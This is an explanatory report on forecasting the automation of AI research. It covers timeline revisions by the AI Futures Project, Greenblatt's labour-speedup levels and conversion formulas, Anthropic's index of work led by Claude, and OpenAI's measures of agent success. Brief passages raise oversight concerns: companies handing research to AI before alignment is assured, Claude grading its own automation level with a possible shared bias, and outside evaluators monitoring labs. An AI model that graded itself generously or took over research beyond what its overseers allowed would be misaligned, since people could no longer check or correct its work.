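Nobody in the first row had a median of 2027, the year in the scenario's title. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. This often happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland moved his dates back almost immediately. After feedback in May 2025, he revised the forecasts from his two models of the superhuman coder from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030.

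The December 2025 forecast was later mostly because the modelling had improved. With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder at the end of 2031, five years later than a comparable version of the old one. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug had inflated the early speedups. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, as did counting experiment compute and updating other estimates.

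In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two. By April the fast trend had continued, and the AI Futures Project had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete, from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. His date therefore moved both because AI had improved faster than he expected and because he now thought the milestone required less.

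In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The forecasters had added the methods based on coding speedup and revenue because nobody could say what length of task corresponded to an Automated Coder. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

The largest change so far came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In April, Lifland had not expected AI to take over even coding until mid-2030. The main cause of the change was METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI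 was making overall progress there 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

So the model was wrong about much the same quantity that its makers had revised in December, which is how much AI helps before it can do everything. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler methods put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median was February 2027, but it was later among runs that also matched the smaller speedup of May. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Much of the evidence also comes from a single company. The direction of the change is well supported, but the exact year is much less so.

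Other forecasters gave later dates. Greenblatt's medians in spring 2026 were early 2031 for parity in AI research and about three and a half years later for top-expert-dominating AI. He forecast that AI would reach parity in late 2034 in everything needed to win wars and to maintain and improve AI, including mining and manufacturing. He had already nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 that spring, from about 15%. According to Redwood Research, Cotra's medians were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production.

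All these dates are older than METR's assessment. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's update but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

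Readers of such forecasts can easily misjudge the time between milestones. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and top-expert-dominating AI are three and a half years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects the wait to be only about 1.75 years. Each stage has a small chance of taking extremely long, and those chances accumulate, which pushes the medians for later milestones further out. When one milestone arrives early, the next also tends to follow quickly. *Takeoff Forecast* shows the accumulation on a smaller scale. Its three median gaps add up to about nine months, but its median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is just over a year.

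### Milestones a few months apart

If the milestones follow one another within months, a sequence may be no more useful than one date. In *AI 2027*, nine months separate the superhuman coder from superintelligence, which is less than the uncertainty about when the process begins. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to an AI that can do all white-collar work. He grants that self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. In its November update, the AI Futures Project also moved toward a single milestone, concentrating on the superhuman AI researcher and saying much less about the coder.

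There are practical reasons to expect some time between the stages. A better training method doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains a new system with it. The project's model left out this delay until August 2026, and adding it made very fast sequences less likely. Some research steps also have to happen in order, and adding workers can't shorten all of them. To allow for steps that the model might still be missing, Halstead gave a 25% chance that getting from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI would take at least six months, however fast the model's forecast was. Neither adjustment would turn months into decades, and both matter mostly to someone who expects the whole sequence to take weeks.

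Uncertainty about the gaps between milestones is a better argument for keeping them separate. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three. That left a 40% chance of a longer wait, during which AI would do all the coding. In that case, a single date for "automation" would be badly wrong about either the start or the end of the wait. The evidence since then favours shorter gaps, but it comes from a period when people were still choosing the experiments, so it is a weak guide to what happens once they stop.

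The order of the milestones also matters when the gaps are short, because people have different options at each stage. While AI only writes the code, a company still needs its researchers to set the direction, and they can use the new labour to improve security or check what the systems do. Once AI does the whole job, the company can carry on without them. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow down before that point, because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human intentions. An Automated Coder would be a useful warning for such a policy, although it would come too late in the 15% case where the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. A gap of four months would be long enough to stop a training run or restrict access to a model.

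## The case for measuring a rising speedup instead

AI progress at Anthropic went about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At the end of that year the company still depended on its human researchers, and no AI system had passed the tests for a superhuman AI researcher. A forecaster who only predicts when milestones will be reached can count that year as progress towards the next one, but cannot express how much the research had already changed. Other forecasters prefer to track the speedup itself, which was barely above one a few years ago and has been rising since.

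### Levels defined by labour speedup

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed measuring the speedup in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He calls a system a "3x AI" if it helps an AI company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees run three times as fast would. The definition assumes that the company spends as much on running the AI as it pays in salaries, uses it widely, and has had perhaps six months to get used to it. The employees in the comparison have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. Faster work on chip design does not count.

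The spending limit matters because reasoning models often do better on a task when they generate more reasoning, which costs more. A system that could finish a project only at enormous cost would pass a capability test with no spending limit, but it would add little to the labour speedup.

Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would feel about as smart as a weak junior engineer, someone in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires. It would know far more than that person and work faster and more persistently, but it would sometimes do very stupid things. A 10x AI would feel like a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. Beyond that, he used a named level, top-expert-dominating AI, at which human work no longer adds anything. His definition also requires the AI to work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. He thought the labour speedup at that level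 might be above 30 but found it very hard to estimate.

Greenblatt's descriptions of how smart each system would feel have turned out to be inaccurate. A commenter on the post thought OpenAI's o3 already seemed as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google, well above the description of a 3x AI. But Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the speedup in research engineering was only about 1.4x at the start of 2026, with newer models in use. Greenblatt had expected this kind of problem and didn't want to define levels by apparent intelligence, because people already disagreed radically about it.

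He also wasn't confident that the length of the tasks an AI can complete was the variable that mattered, and he didn't know how anyone would measure it, even in principle. He tentatively guessed that a 3x AI would manage tasks of about four hours and a 10x AI tasks of about two days. METR has since shown that researchers can measure task length, at least for some kinds of work, but his doubt about its importance looks justified. By spring 2026, AI agents could do months of useful work on software projects whose results were easy to check, but Kwa put the labour speedup from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5.

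Overall progress is a less suitable measure for Greenblatt's purpose because it also depends on how many chips a company has. If two companies use the same AI system, the one with more chips for experiments will see its progress speed up more, even though its AI is no more capable.

### From labour to overall progress

Someone who wants to know how fast AI will improve still has to convert the labour speedup into an overall one. Greenblatt does this with a short formula:

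overall speedup = 2/5 × [(labour speedup − 1) × (1 − compute penalty) + 1] + 3/5

The compute penalty is the fraction of the extra labour that goes to waste because experiments also need chips. The expression in square brackets is the software speedup. Greenblatt assumes that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress and that the other three-fifths, which comes from more computing power, continues at its old pace.

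A labour speedup of 3 adds two units of labour to the original one. With no penalty, software progress is three times as fast and overall progress is 1.8 times as fast. With a penalty of 25%, Greenblatt's best guess at this level, the two extra units count as only one and a half, so software progress is 2.5 times as fast and overall progress 1.6 times. With a penalty of 50%, software progress is twice as fast and overall progress 1.4 times.

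The penalty should rise as labour gets faster. Greenblatt compares it to income tax brackets, because the first doubling of labour loses little to the shortage of chips and the fourth loses much more. He estimates that a 10x AI would give an overall speedup of about 3.2x, which implies a penalty of 39%.

He also suggests a simpler rule as a reasonable starting guess, which is that the software speedup is the square root of the labour speedup. The rule follows from a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, if labour and experiment compute matter equally:

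software progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

With the same chips, four times the labour makes software progress twice as fast. To make it four times as fast, a company would need four times as much labour and four times as many chips.

The square-root rule gives much lower results than the formula, even though Greenblatt offers both in the same passage. The table uses his two-fifths share throughout.

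| Labour speedup | Overall, no penalty | Overall, Greenblatt's estimate | Overall, 50% penalty | Overall, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

In the formula, the square-root rule equals a penalty of 63% at a labour speedup of 3 and 76% at 10. So a forecaster who knows only that a company has a 10x AI could expect its progress to be anywhere from about two to more than four times as fast. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the labour figure separate, as Greenblatt does, but it also makes that figure alone a poor guide to dates.

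By April 2026 Greenblatt was raising labour to the power 0.55 and compute to 0.45, and using a software share of two-thirds. With those values, a labour speedup of 10 gives an overall speedup of 2.7.

Kwa uses the newer exponents to show how much counting only the speedup from AI can leave out. If a company's computing power grew eightfold over two years while its labour speedup reached 3.5, its research would go about 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI would account for a factor of two, and the added computing power for the rest. A safety threshold that counted only AI's contribution might only just have been reached by then, even though research had sped up by much more.

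Whitfill and Wu describe a family of models with one number, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. The Cobb-Douglas model is the middle case, where σ = 1. If the two inputs matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour at σ = 1 and about six times at σ = 2, where labour replaces compute more easily. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because software progress could never go more than twice as fast without more chips.

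In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that extra labour matters a lot. They ask readers to imagine a company with the usual amount of compute but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects that company to make much less algorithmic progress, they argue, should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

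The comparison makes the labour baseline easier to picture, but the inference from slow researchers to fast ones depends on σ. Under the square-root rule, cutting labour to a tenth slows software progress by a factor of 3.2, and ten times the labour speeds it up by the same factor. At σ = 0.5, the cut slows progress by a factor of 5.5, while the increase speeds it up by a factor of only 1.8. A person could therefore believe, without contradiction, that slow researchers would be disastrous and fast ones only moderately helpful.

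### Working backwards from a doubling

METR's assessment concerned overall progress, so in November 2026 Cotra ran the conversion in reverse to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. If AI doubles the overall pace and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to more than double, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times its old pace. She widened this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it were both uncertain. She then squared it, assuming that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, to get a labour speedup of between 4 and 9.

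That is the speedup needed at the start. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by adding staff and chips. Staff numbers are still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger speedup just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks the speedup needed after several months may be about tenfold, though she calls this figure very uncertain. She notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold speedup Anthropic's staff report informally.

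Cotra pictures a labour speedup of 10 as a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

Greenblatt's original two-fifths share gives a higher starting figure than Cotra's. Software progress would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, and the square of 3.5 is about 12. The table shows how the figure depends on software's share of progress and on the rule for labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

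| Software's share of progress | Software speedup needed | Labour speedup, square-root rule | Labour speedup, 0.55 exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fifths | 3.5 | 12 | 10 |
| One-half | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 | 6 | 5 |

The match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is therefore weak confirmation, since other reasonable assumptions would have given 5 or well over 12. Converting in the other direction is just as uncertain. A labour speedup of 12 gives an overall speedup of 2 with Greenblatt's original share and the square-root rule, but almost 3 with his values from April 2026. In July Kwa had estimated that a labour speedup of 3.5 would be enough to double the overall pace. He applied the 0.55 exponent directly to that pace, which leaves out progress from larger training runs.

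Squaring also magnifies any error in the measured pace. If software is half of progress, an overall speedup of 1.5 implies a labour speedup of 4, and an overall speedup of 2.5 implies 16.

Tadepalli also objects that Anthropic's experiment compute was growing. When a company's researchers become faster, it has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and the extra chips then produce some of the acceleration. Under the square-root rule, if experiment compute had doubled on top of its usual growth, the labour speedup needed to triple software progress would fall from 9 times to 4.5 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct contribution was less than half of the acceleration. Cotra's basic point still holds, because even the lower figure would mean that researchers were working several times as fast as they could without AI.

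### Extrapolating the gain from coding

Forecasting from a speedup requires estimating how fast it is rising. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues introduced a simple way to make such a forecast for coding. They assume that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially and estimate when it will reach the level of an Automated Coder.

They subtract one because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. An uplift of 1.5 is a gain of 0.5, and they expect this gain to keep doubling. If the uplift itself doubled every five months and stood at 2 today, it would have been 0.5 ten months ago, meaning that AI made programmers half as fast. If the gain doubles instead, it shrinks towards zero further back in time, so the uplift stays above one.

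Kokotajlo's median inputs were a coding uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain (the uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. On these inputs, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

Kokotajlo's starting value is a compromise between a METR study of developers and a survey of Anthropic's staff. He treats the study's figure of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The survey gave an average of 4. Surveys of the staff also suggested that the gain had grown twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong new model lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months. He chose five months, partly because colleagues he trusts thought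 the growth was slower. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, the doubling time stays the same.

The forecast is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others. Each row below makes one change to Kokotajlo's example.

| Change | Doublings left | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
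| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5 | 25 |

The uplift of 32 is the median in the AI Futures Project's full model. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lowered it to 20 for the simple version because companies can accept AI systems that do some coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Using 20 instead of 32 changes the forecast date by less than four months, so uncertainty about what an Automated Coder requires affects a forecast based on uplift much less than one based on task length. However, task length is easier to measure than uplift.

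In the full model, the gain doubles faster as automation approaches. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, as in Kwa's model, but the curve's upper limit is above 100%, so it reaches 100% at a definite level of capability, where people have no coding tasks left. The forecasters set the curve by entering today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model then calculates how capable an Automated Coder has to be. Far from full automation, the result looks almost the same as the simple extrapolation.

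Coding uplift may be the wrong speedup to extrapolate, however. Kwa shows that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output is compatible with a wide range of uplifts. The uplift per hour of coding could be as low as about 4 if researchers used the time they saved to write even more code, or as high as 23, at the edge of what Kwa finds plausible, if they moved to other work. By Kokotajlo's test, a coding uplift of 20, the same output would mean either that the Automated Coder was a year or so away or that it had already arrived. The labour speedup stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 in both cases.

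The AI Futures Project's November update relied more on other measures. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold overall speedup for Anthropic. If software is two-thirds of progress, the square-root rule converts that into a labour speedup of about 4. Coding uplift should be higher than that, because coding is the part of the job where AI helps most, but Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of only 2.5 by November. Either his starting value was too low or the gain was doubling faster than he thought. If coding uplift was also about 4 in November and nothing else changed, it would reach 20 about 13 months later, near the end of 2027.

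Two of the simpler methods in the update extrapolate a speedup. One assumes that the labour speedup staff report will keep growing exponentially, which gives a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think steady exponential growth may be too slow, because it leaves out how faster research speeds up AI progress itself, but also that the reported speedups may be too high.

The other method measures how much the software speedup grows with each extra point on a capabilities index. That growth per point has itself been rising, and extrapolating the rise gives a date of December 2027 if the staff reports are right. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, the date becomes July 2027, because the whole speedup must then have appeared within twelve months.

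### A baseline that no longer exists

A labour speedup is hard to measure because it compares work with and without AI, and fewer and fewer people work without it. Kwa reports that METR could no longer run a randomised experiment on AI's effect on developers because too many of them were unwilling to work without AI.

The comparison is also hard to imagine now that AI companies use AI in training itself. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that developers of reasoning models use earlier models to generate training data and grade answers. Without those models, a company might be unable to build a comparable system even if its employees worked at twice their normal speed. By the original definition, a fairly ordinary model that helped train the first reasoning models could count as a 2x AI, although it did little of the researchers' work.

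Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do. Writing a data filter counts, but running a model through millions of practice problems does not. He acknowledged that this makes the definition less precise. He also suggested measuring only the speedup of research engineers, which companies could test in experiments. This measure would be clearer for now but less meaningful later, when engineering is no longer most of what AI contributes.

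The commenter then described the opposite failure, in which an AI could be mediocre at the tasks people usually do but extremely good at mass-producing training problems, and these might prove so valuable that progress took off. Under the revised definition, the labour speedup would stay below 2 throughout. Greenblatt responded by combining two tests, so that a system qualifies if it doubles the speed of typical human work or if overall progress goes more than 1.5 times as fast. This covers the commenter's case, but it brings back the dependence on chips that he had wanted to avoid.

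The problem gets worse with time. In 2026, many researchers can still remember how long a project took before coding agents, so their estimates have some basis. Someone who has never designed an experiment without AI will have much less basis for answering the same survey.

### Changes that a smooth number can hide

A labour speedup can also rise steadily past an important change. When AI takes over the hunch and the final judgement in the data filter project, the company no longer needs a person who understands the experiment, but a chart of labour speedup might show only another year of growth. Greenblatt partly accepts this objection. He thinks the number becomes less helpful once human work is obsolete, so his scale ends in named levels. He later wished he had included the full automation of AI research among them.

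A single measurement of the speedup also can't show whether progress will reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The recent evidence made him much more confident in the first step. He updated less on the second, because a doubling rules out the strictest views about scarce compute, but a shortage could still begin to matter later. On the third, he notes that part of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than before, for example through reinforcement learning. Two companies could therefore both report a doubling, even if one then kept accelerating and the other slowed down.

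Defenders of the measure can answer that repeated measurements would tell these companies apart. Mowshowitz describes the clear start of self-improvement as a time when people are increasingly out of the loop and each advance brings the next one sooner. Unlike a date for the last human task, a series of speedup measurements could provide evidence of the second part, provided that the company also tracks how many chips it is adding.

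Some researchers doubt that a large speedup would matter as much as these forecasts imply. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models.

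His scenario fits a labour speedup of 2 or 3 better than one of 10. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, then in the Cobb-Douglas model their code output would have to increase a hundredfold for coding alone to make them ten times as productive. Even if Anthropic's code output doubled again between spring and autumn 2026, it would account for a labour speedup of only 4. So if Cotra's estimate of 10 is right, AI must already be helping a great deal with the parts of research that Lambert expects to stay difficult.

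## The case for counting task by task

A labour speedup of 10 would mean that AI helps researchers enormously, but forecasters still wouldn't know which parts of the research AI has changed. They have to look at the parts separately to learn whether AI only writes the code or also chooses the experiments. This view treats AI research as a collection of tasks that AI takes over at different times. AI has largely taken over some tasks already and is taking over others now, while a few may stay with people for years. Forecasters then need a list of the tasks and a way to judge how far AI has got with each.

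### Sixty tasks and six levels

Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. Its closest match for a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything the researcher does. In June 2026 Epoch AI therefore drew up a list of tasks specific to AI research, based on a review of earlier work and its own brainstorming.

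The list has over sixty tasks in six categories. "Decide" covers what to work on and where to put resources, "Design" covers research ideas and engineering plans, and "Build" covers code and datasets. "Run" includes training runs, hardware and the service that delivers models to users. "Analyse" and "Communicate" cover interpreting results and sharing them. One group of tasks within "Run" is watching a training run, catching problems and getting the run back on track. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and it made finer divisions where a task depends on research taste, because people disagree most about those tasks.

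Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI systems automate it. For writing the data filter, the levels might look like this.

| Automation level | What AI contributes | Writing the data filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The researcher writes it alone |
| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience | AI looks up a command she has forgotten |
| 2, assists | Real speedups on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI drafts some functions and she checks every line |
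| 3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI writes each component to her instructions and she fits them together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for a filter that removes repetitive pages and reviews the finished version |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI builds, tests and installs the filter by itself |

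The hunch that repetitive text was a problem might rate a 1 and the code a 4 in the same week. A single date or speedup can't show that difference.

Epoch AI argues that forecasters who use other methods extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Task length, for instance, is measured on tests that resemble only part of an AI researcher's job. An AI system that can adapt a small language model may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. With a list of tasks, a forecaster can at least see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

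Epoch AI made the ratings itself. It describes them as quite subjective and calls the list a first attempt. Two companies soon used the list with data that outsiders don't have.

### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, using Epoch AI's levels. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate copies of Claude assigned the automation levels.

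In August, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% as the share Claude led in March, which is consistent with the February figure.

The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, and any extrapolation from that rise depends on the shape of the curve. The table shows three common shapes fitted to those two points, taking the February share as 1%.

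| Assumed shape | AI leads 90% of the work | AI leads 99% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| S-shaped curve | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Constant doubling time | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2026 |

A share can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. Kwa and the AI Futures Project use an S-shaped curve, but two data points can't confirm that this is the right shape, or that the last tenth of the work will be as easy to hand over as the second tenth.

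The steepness also depends partly on where the line between levels falls. If more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and only 26% is at level 4, then at least 64% is at level 3, one level short of being counted. With so much work close to the boundary, one better model or a change in habits can move a large share of it across in a few months. A slightly more generous grader would also move a large share across, so it matters that Claude did the grading. Using separate copies of Claude to investigate and to grade guards against some mistakes, but not against a bias that all the copies share.

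The curve also would not end at full automation. When Claude leads every task, people will still supervise, correct and approve its work, and the index has so far found no fully autonomous work from which to draw a trend. The step from level 4 to level 5 also depends on more than the AI's ability. If a company stopped reviewing its AI's code, that task would rise to level 5 without any improvement in the AI. A cautious company could keep the task at level 4 for years after its AI stopped needing the review. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

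Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could resolve some of the doubt about the grading by rating a sample of the same tasks themselves.

### Success by length and kind of task

OpenAI has measured how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) first sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total.

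Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Counting task by task captures this kind of change well, because a whole task passed from people to agents without any event that a forecaster would call a milestone.

To estimate success, OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would probably take a person and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. The September analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Success rates had generally risen since January, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

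In November OpenAI published a follow-up report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with an updated method and a stricter measure that counts only success without human intervention. EconoTimes reports the main results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

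OpenAI's success rate rose fast, but much more slowly than Anthropic's index. At OpenAI, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) doubled about every four to five months. At Anthropic, the corresponding ratio (work that Claude leads divided by the rest) doubled in little more than a month. The companies measure different things, so the comparison can't show which is automating faster. But it suggests caution about using Anthropic's curve to measure how quickly AI is becoming more capable.

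The kind of task mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users, so an average of the two rates would not show how well agents did at either task.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and the effect on success rates could be large. Suppose half the delegated tasks are monitoring and half are serving code. At the rates above, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If the researchers learn from experience and make three-quarters of the tasks monitoring, success rises to about 66% even though the agents haven't changed. But researchers who come to trust an agent also give it harder work, so a better agent may show the same success rate as the old one. September's report found researchers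 delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year, which suggests that the November figures could understate the improvement. The 46% is the success rate on tasks that someone thought worth giving to an agent, not on all the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI.

### Research without a known answer

Most of the tasks in these counts have a recognisable end, such as a repaired run or a working program. AI systems have improved very quickly at these research tasks. In CORE-Bench, for example, a system has to reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the top of the scale fifteen months later.

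Inventing something is harder to test, because the answer must be good and absent from the system's training data. Suppose testers ask an AI system for a training method as good as one that people have just invented. The test works only while the human method is secret, because once it is published, later models' training data will include it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came closer to testing invention in early 2026, when he gave AI agents the difficult research task of improving something already well optimised. The agents seemed to spend most of their time on small adjustments instead of looking for substantial improvements, and they lost a lot of time waiting for runs to finish. He thought better prompts could easily reduce some of the waste. One task given to models from early 2026 is weak evidence about what AI can invent now.

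Greenblatt also thought that taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to do tasks. One explanation he offered is that taste comes mostly from pre-training, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and carries over poorly between fields. He guessed that pre-training was advancing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, though he thought it might speed up during 2026. P-Zero Research's later finding that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at taste suggests that the gap has narrowed, at least on problems with checkable answers.

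Research taste also covers more than one task. When a researcher chooses the next step in a project, the question is already set and earlier results have ruled out many of the options. An AI system could make this choice slightly better than a colleague every time and still never think of a new training method. A task list can rate the two skills separately, whereas a milestone that requires "research taste" has to combine them.

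### Why easy checking matters

Greenblatt argues in the same Redwood Research post that a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, and that how easily the AI can check its own work matters more. On his large software projects, agents could recover from bad decisions because tests exposed the mistakes. Several agents can also write tests independently, which reduces the harm from a bad test.

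When a task's results are easy to check, developers can reward correct answers during reinforcement learning, and the finished system can check its own work as it goes. On some tasks, checking helps only during training, because the developer can grade the result but the AI can't easily do so itself. Greenblatt thinks performance drops more from tasks the AI can check itself to these tasks than from these to tasks that are hard for anyone to grade.

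In March 2026 he estimated that AI could succeed half the time on easily checked software projects that would take a person between a month and several years, if they needed no new ideas. That was about twenty times the length of the tasks AI could manage in METR's standard tests, and he had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of an AI company, AI could manage work only half to a third as long as in METR's tests. The length of work AI could handle could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between two tasks at the same company. These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on his own trials, and AI has improved since. He also expected that at the end of 2026 AI would succeed nine times out of ten only on tasks that take a person hours or days, even if they were easily checked.

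Little of AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. Greenblatt puts writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification in this category, since the AI can compare its output with that of a slower version known to be correct. He also includes simple internal tools and some experiments with prompts, where a benchmark that is easy to run gives the answer. Speeding up a full-scale training run mostly doesn't qualify, because checking whether a change worked requires a large experiment. He is unsure about building practice problems for reinforcement learning, because it is hard to tell whether a problem is sound and nobody knows how much harm a large minority of flawed ones would do.

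His account also helps explain why agents at OpenAI did so badly at serving code, an odd result given that serving code is software. Code that looks correct on one machine may fail or slow down under the load of millions of users, so the check that matters takes a lot of resources and comes late. This explanation is plausible, though OpenAI's figures alone can't confirm it.

Ease of checking suggests the order in which tasks will pass to AI: first those with tests that are easy to run, then those a developer can grade, then the rest. It can also bias the data. If a classifier drops every task whose outcome it can't establish, as OpenAI's did in September, the remaining tasks will tend to be the ones AI does best.

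AI with poor judgement can still do useful work on the later tasks. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, the agents' main weakness was that they made bad choices or mistook poor results for good ones. He partly made up for this by having them do everything far more thoroughly than a person would, including much work of little value. They then completed pieces of straightforward projects that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks. An AI can therefore take over a task before it is good at the skill the task seems to require, provided that labour and experiments are cheap.

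### What a count of tasks can miss

A company-wide share is an average, so it can hide the most important case. Suppose a company has fifty equal lines of research and hands one of them entirely to AI. Its fully autonomous share rises by only two percentage points, but if that line is about making AI agents better at research, it could affect later progress more than the other forty-nine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes an Anthropic project that comes close to such a handoff. The agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. A rating for a whole category of work could stay at level 3 while a few projects within it ran this way.

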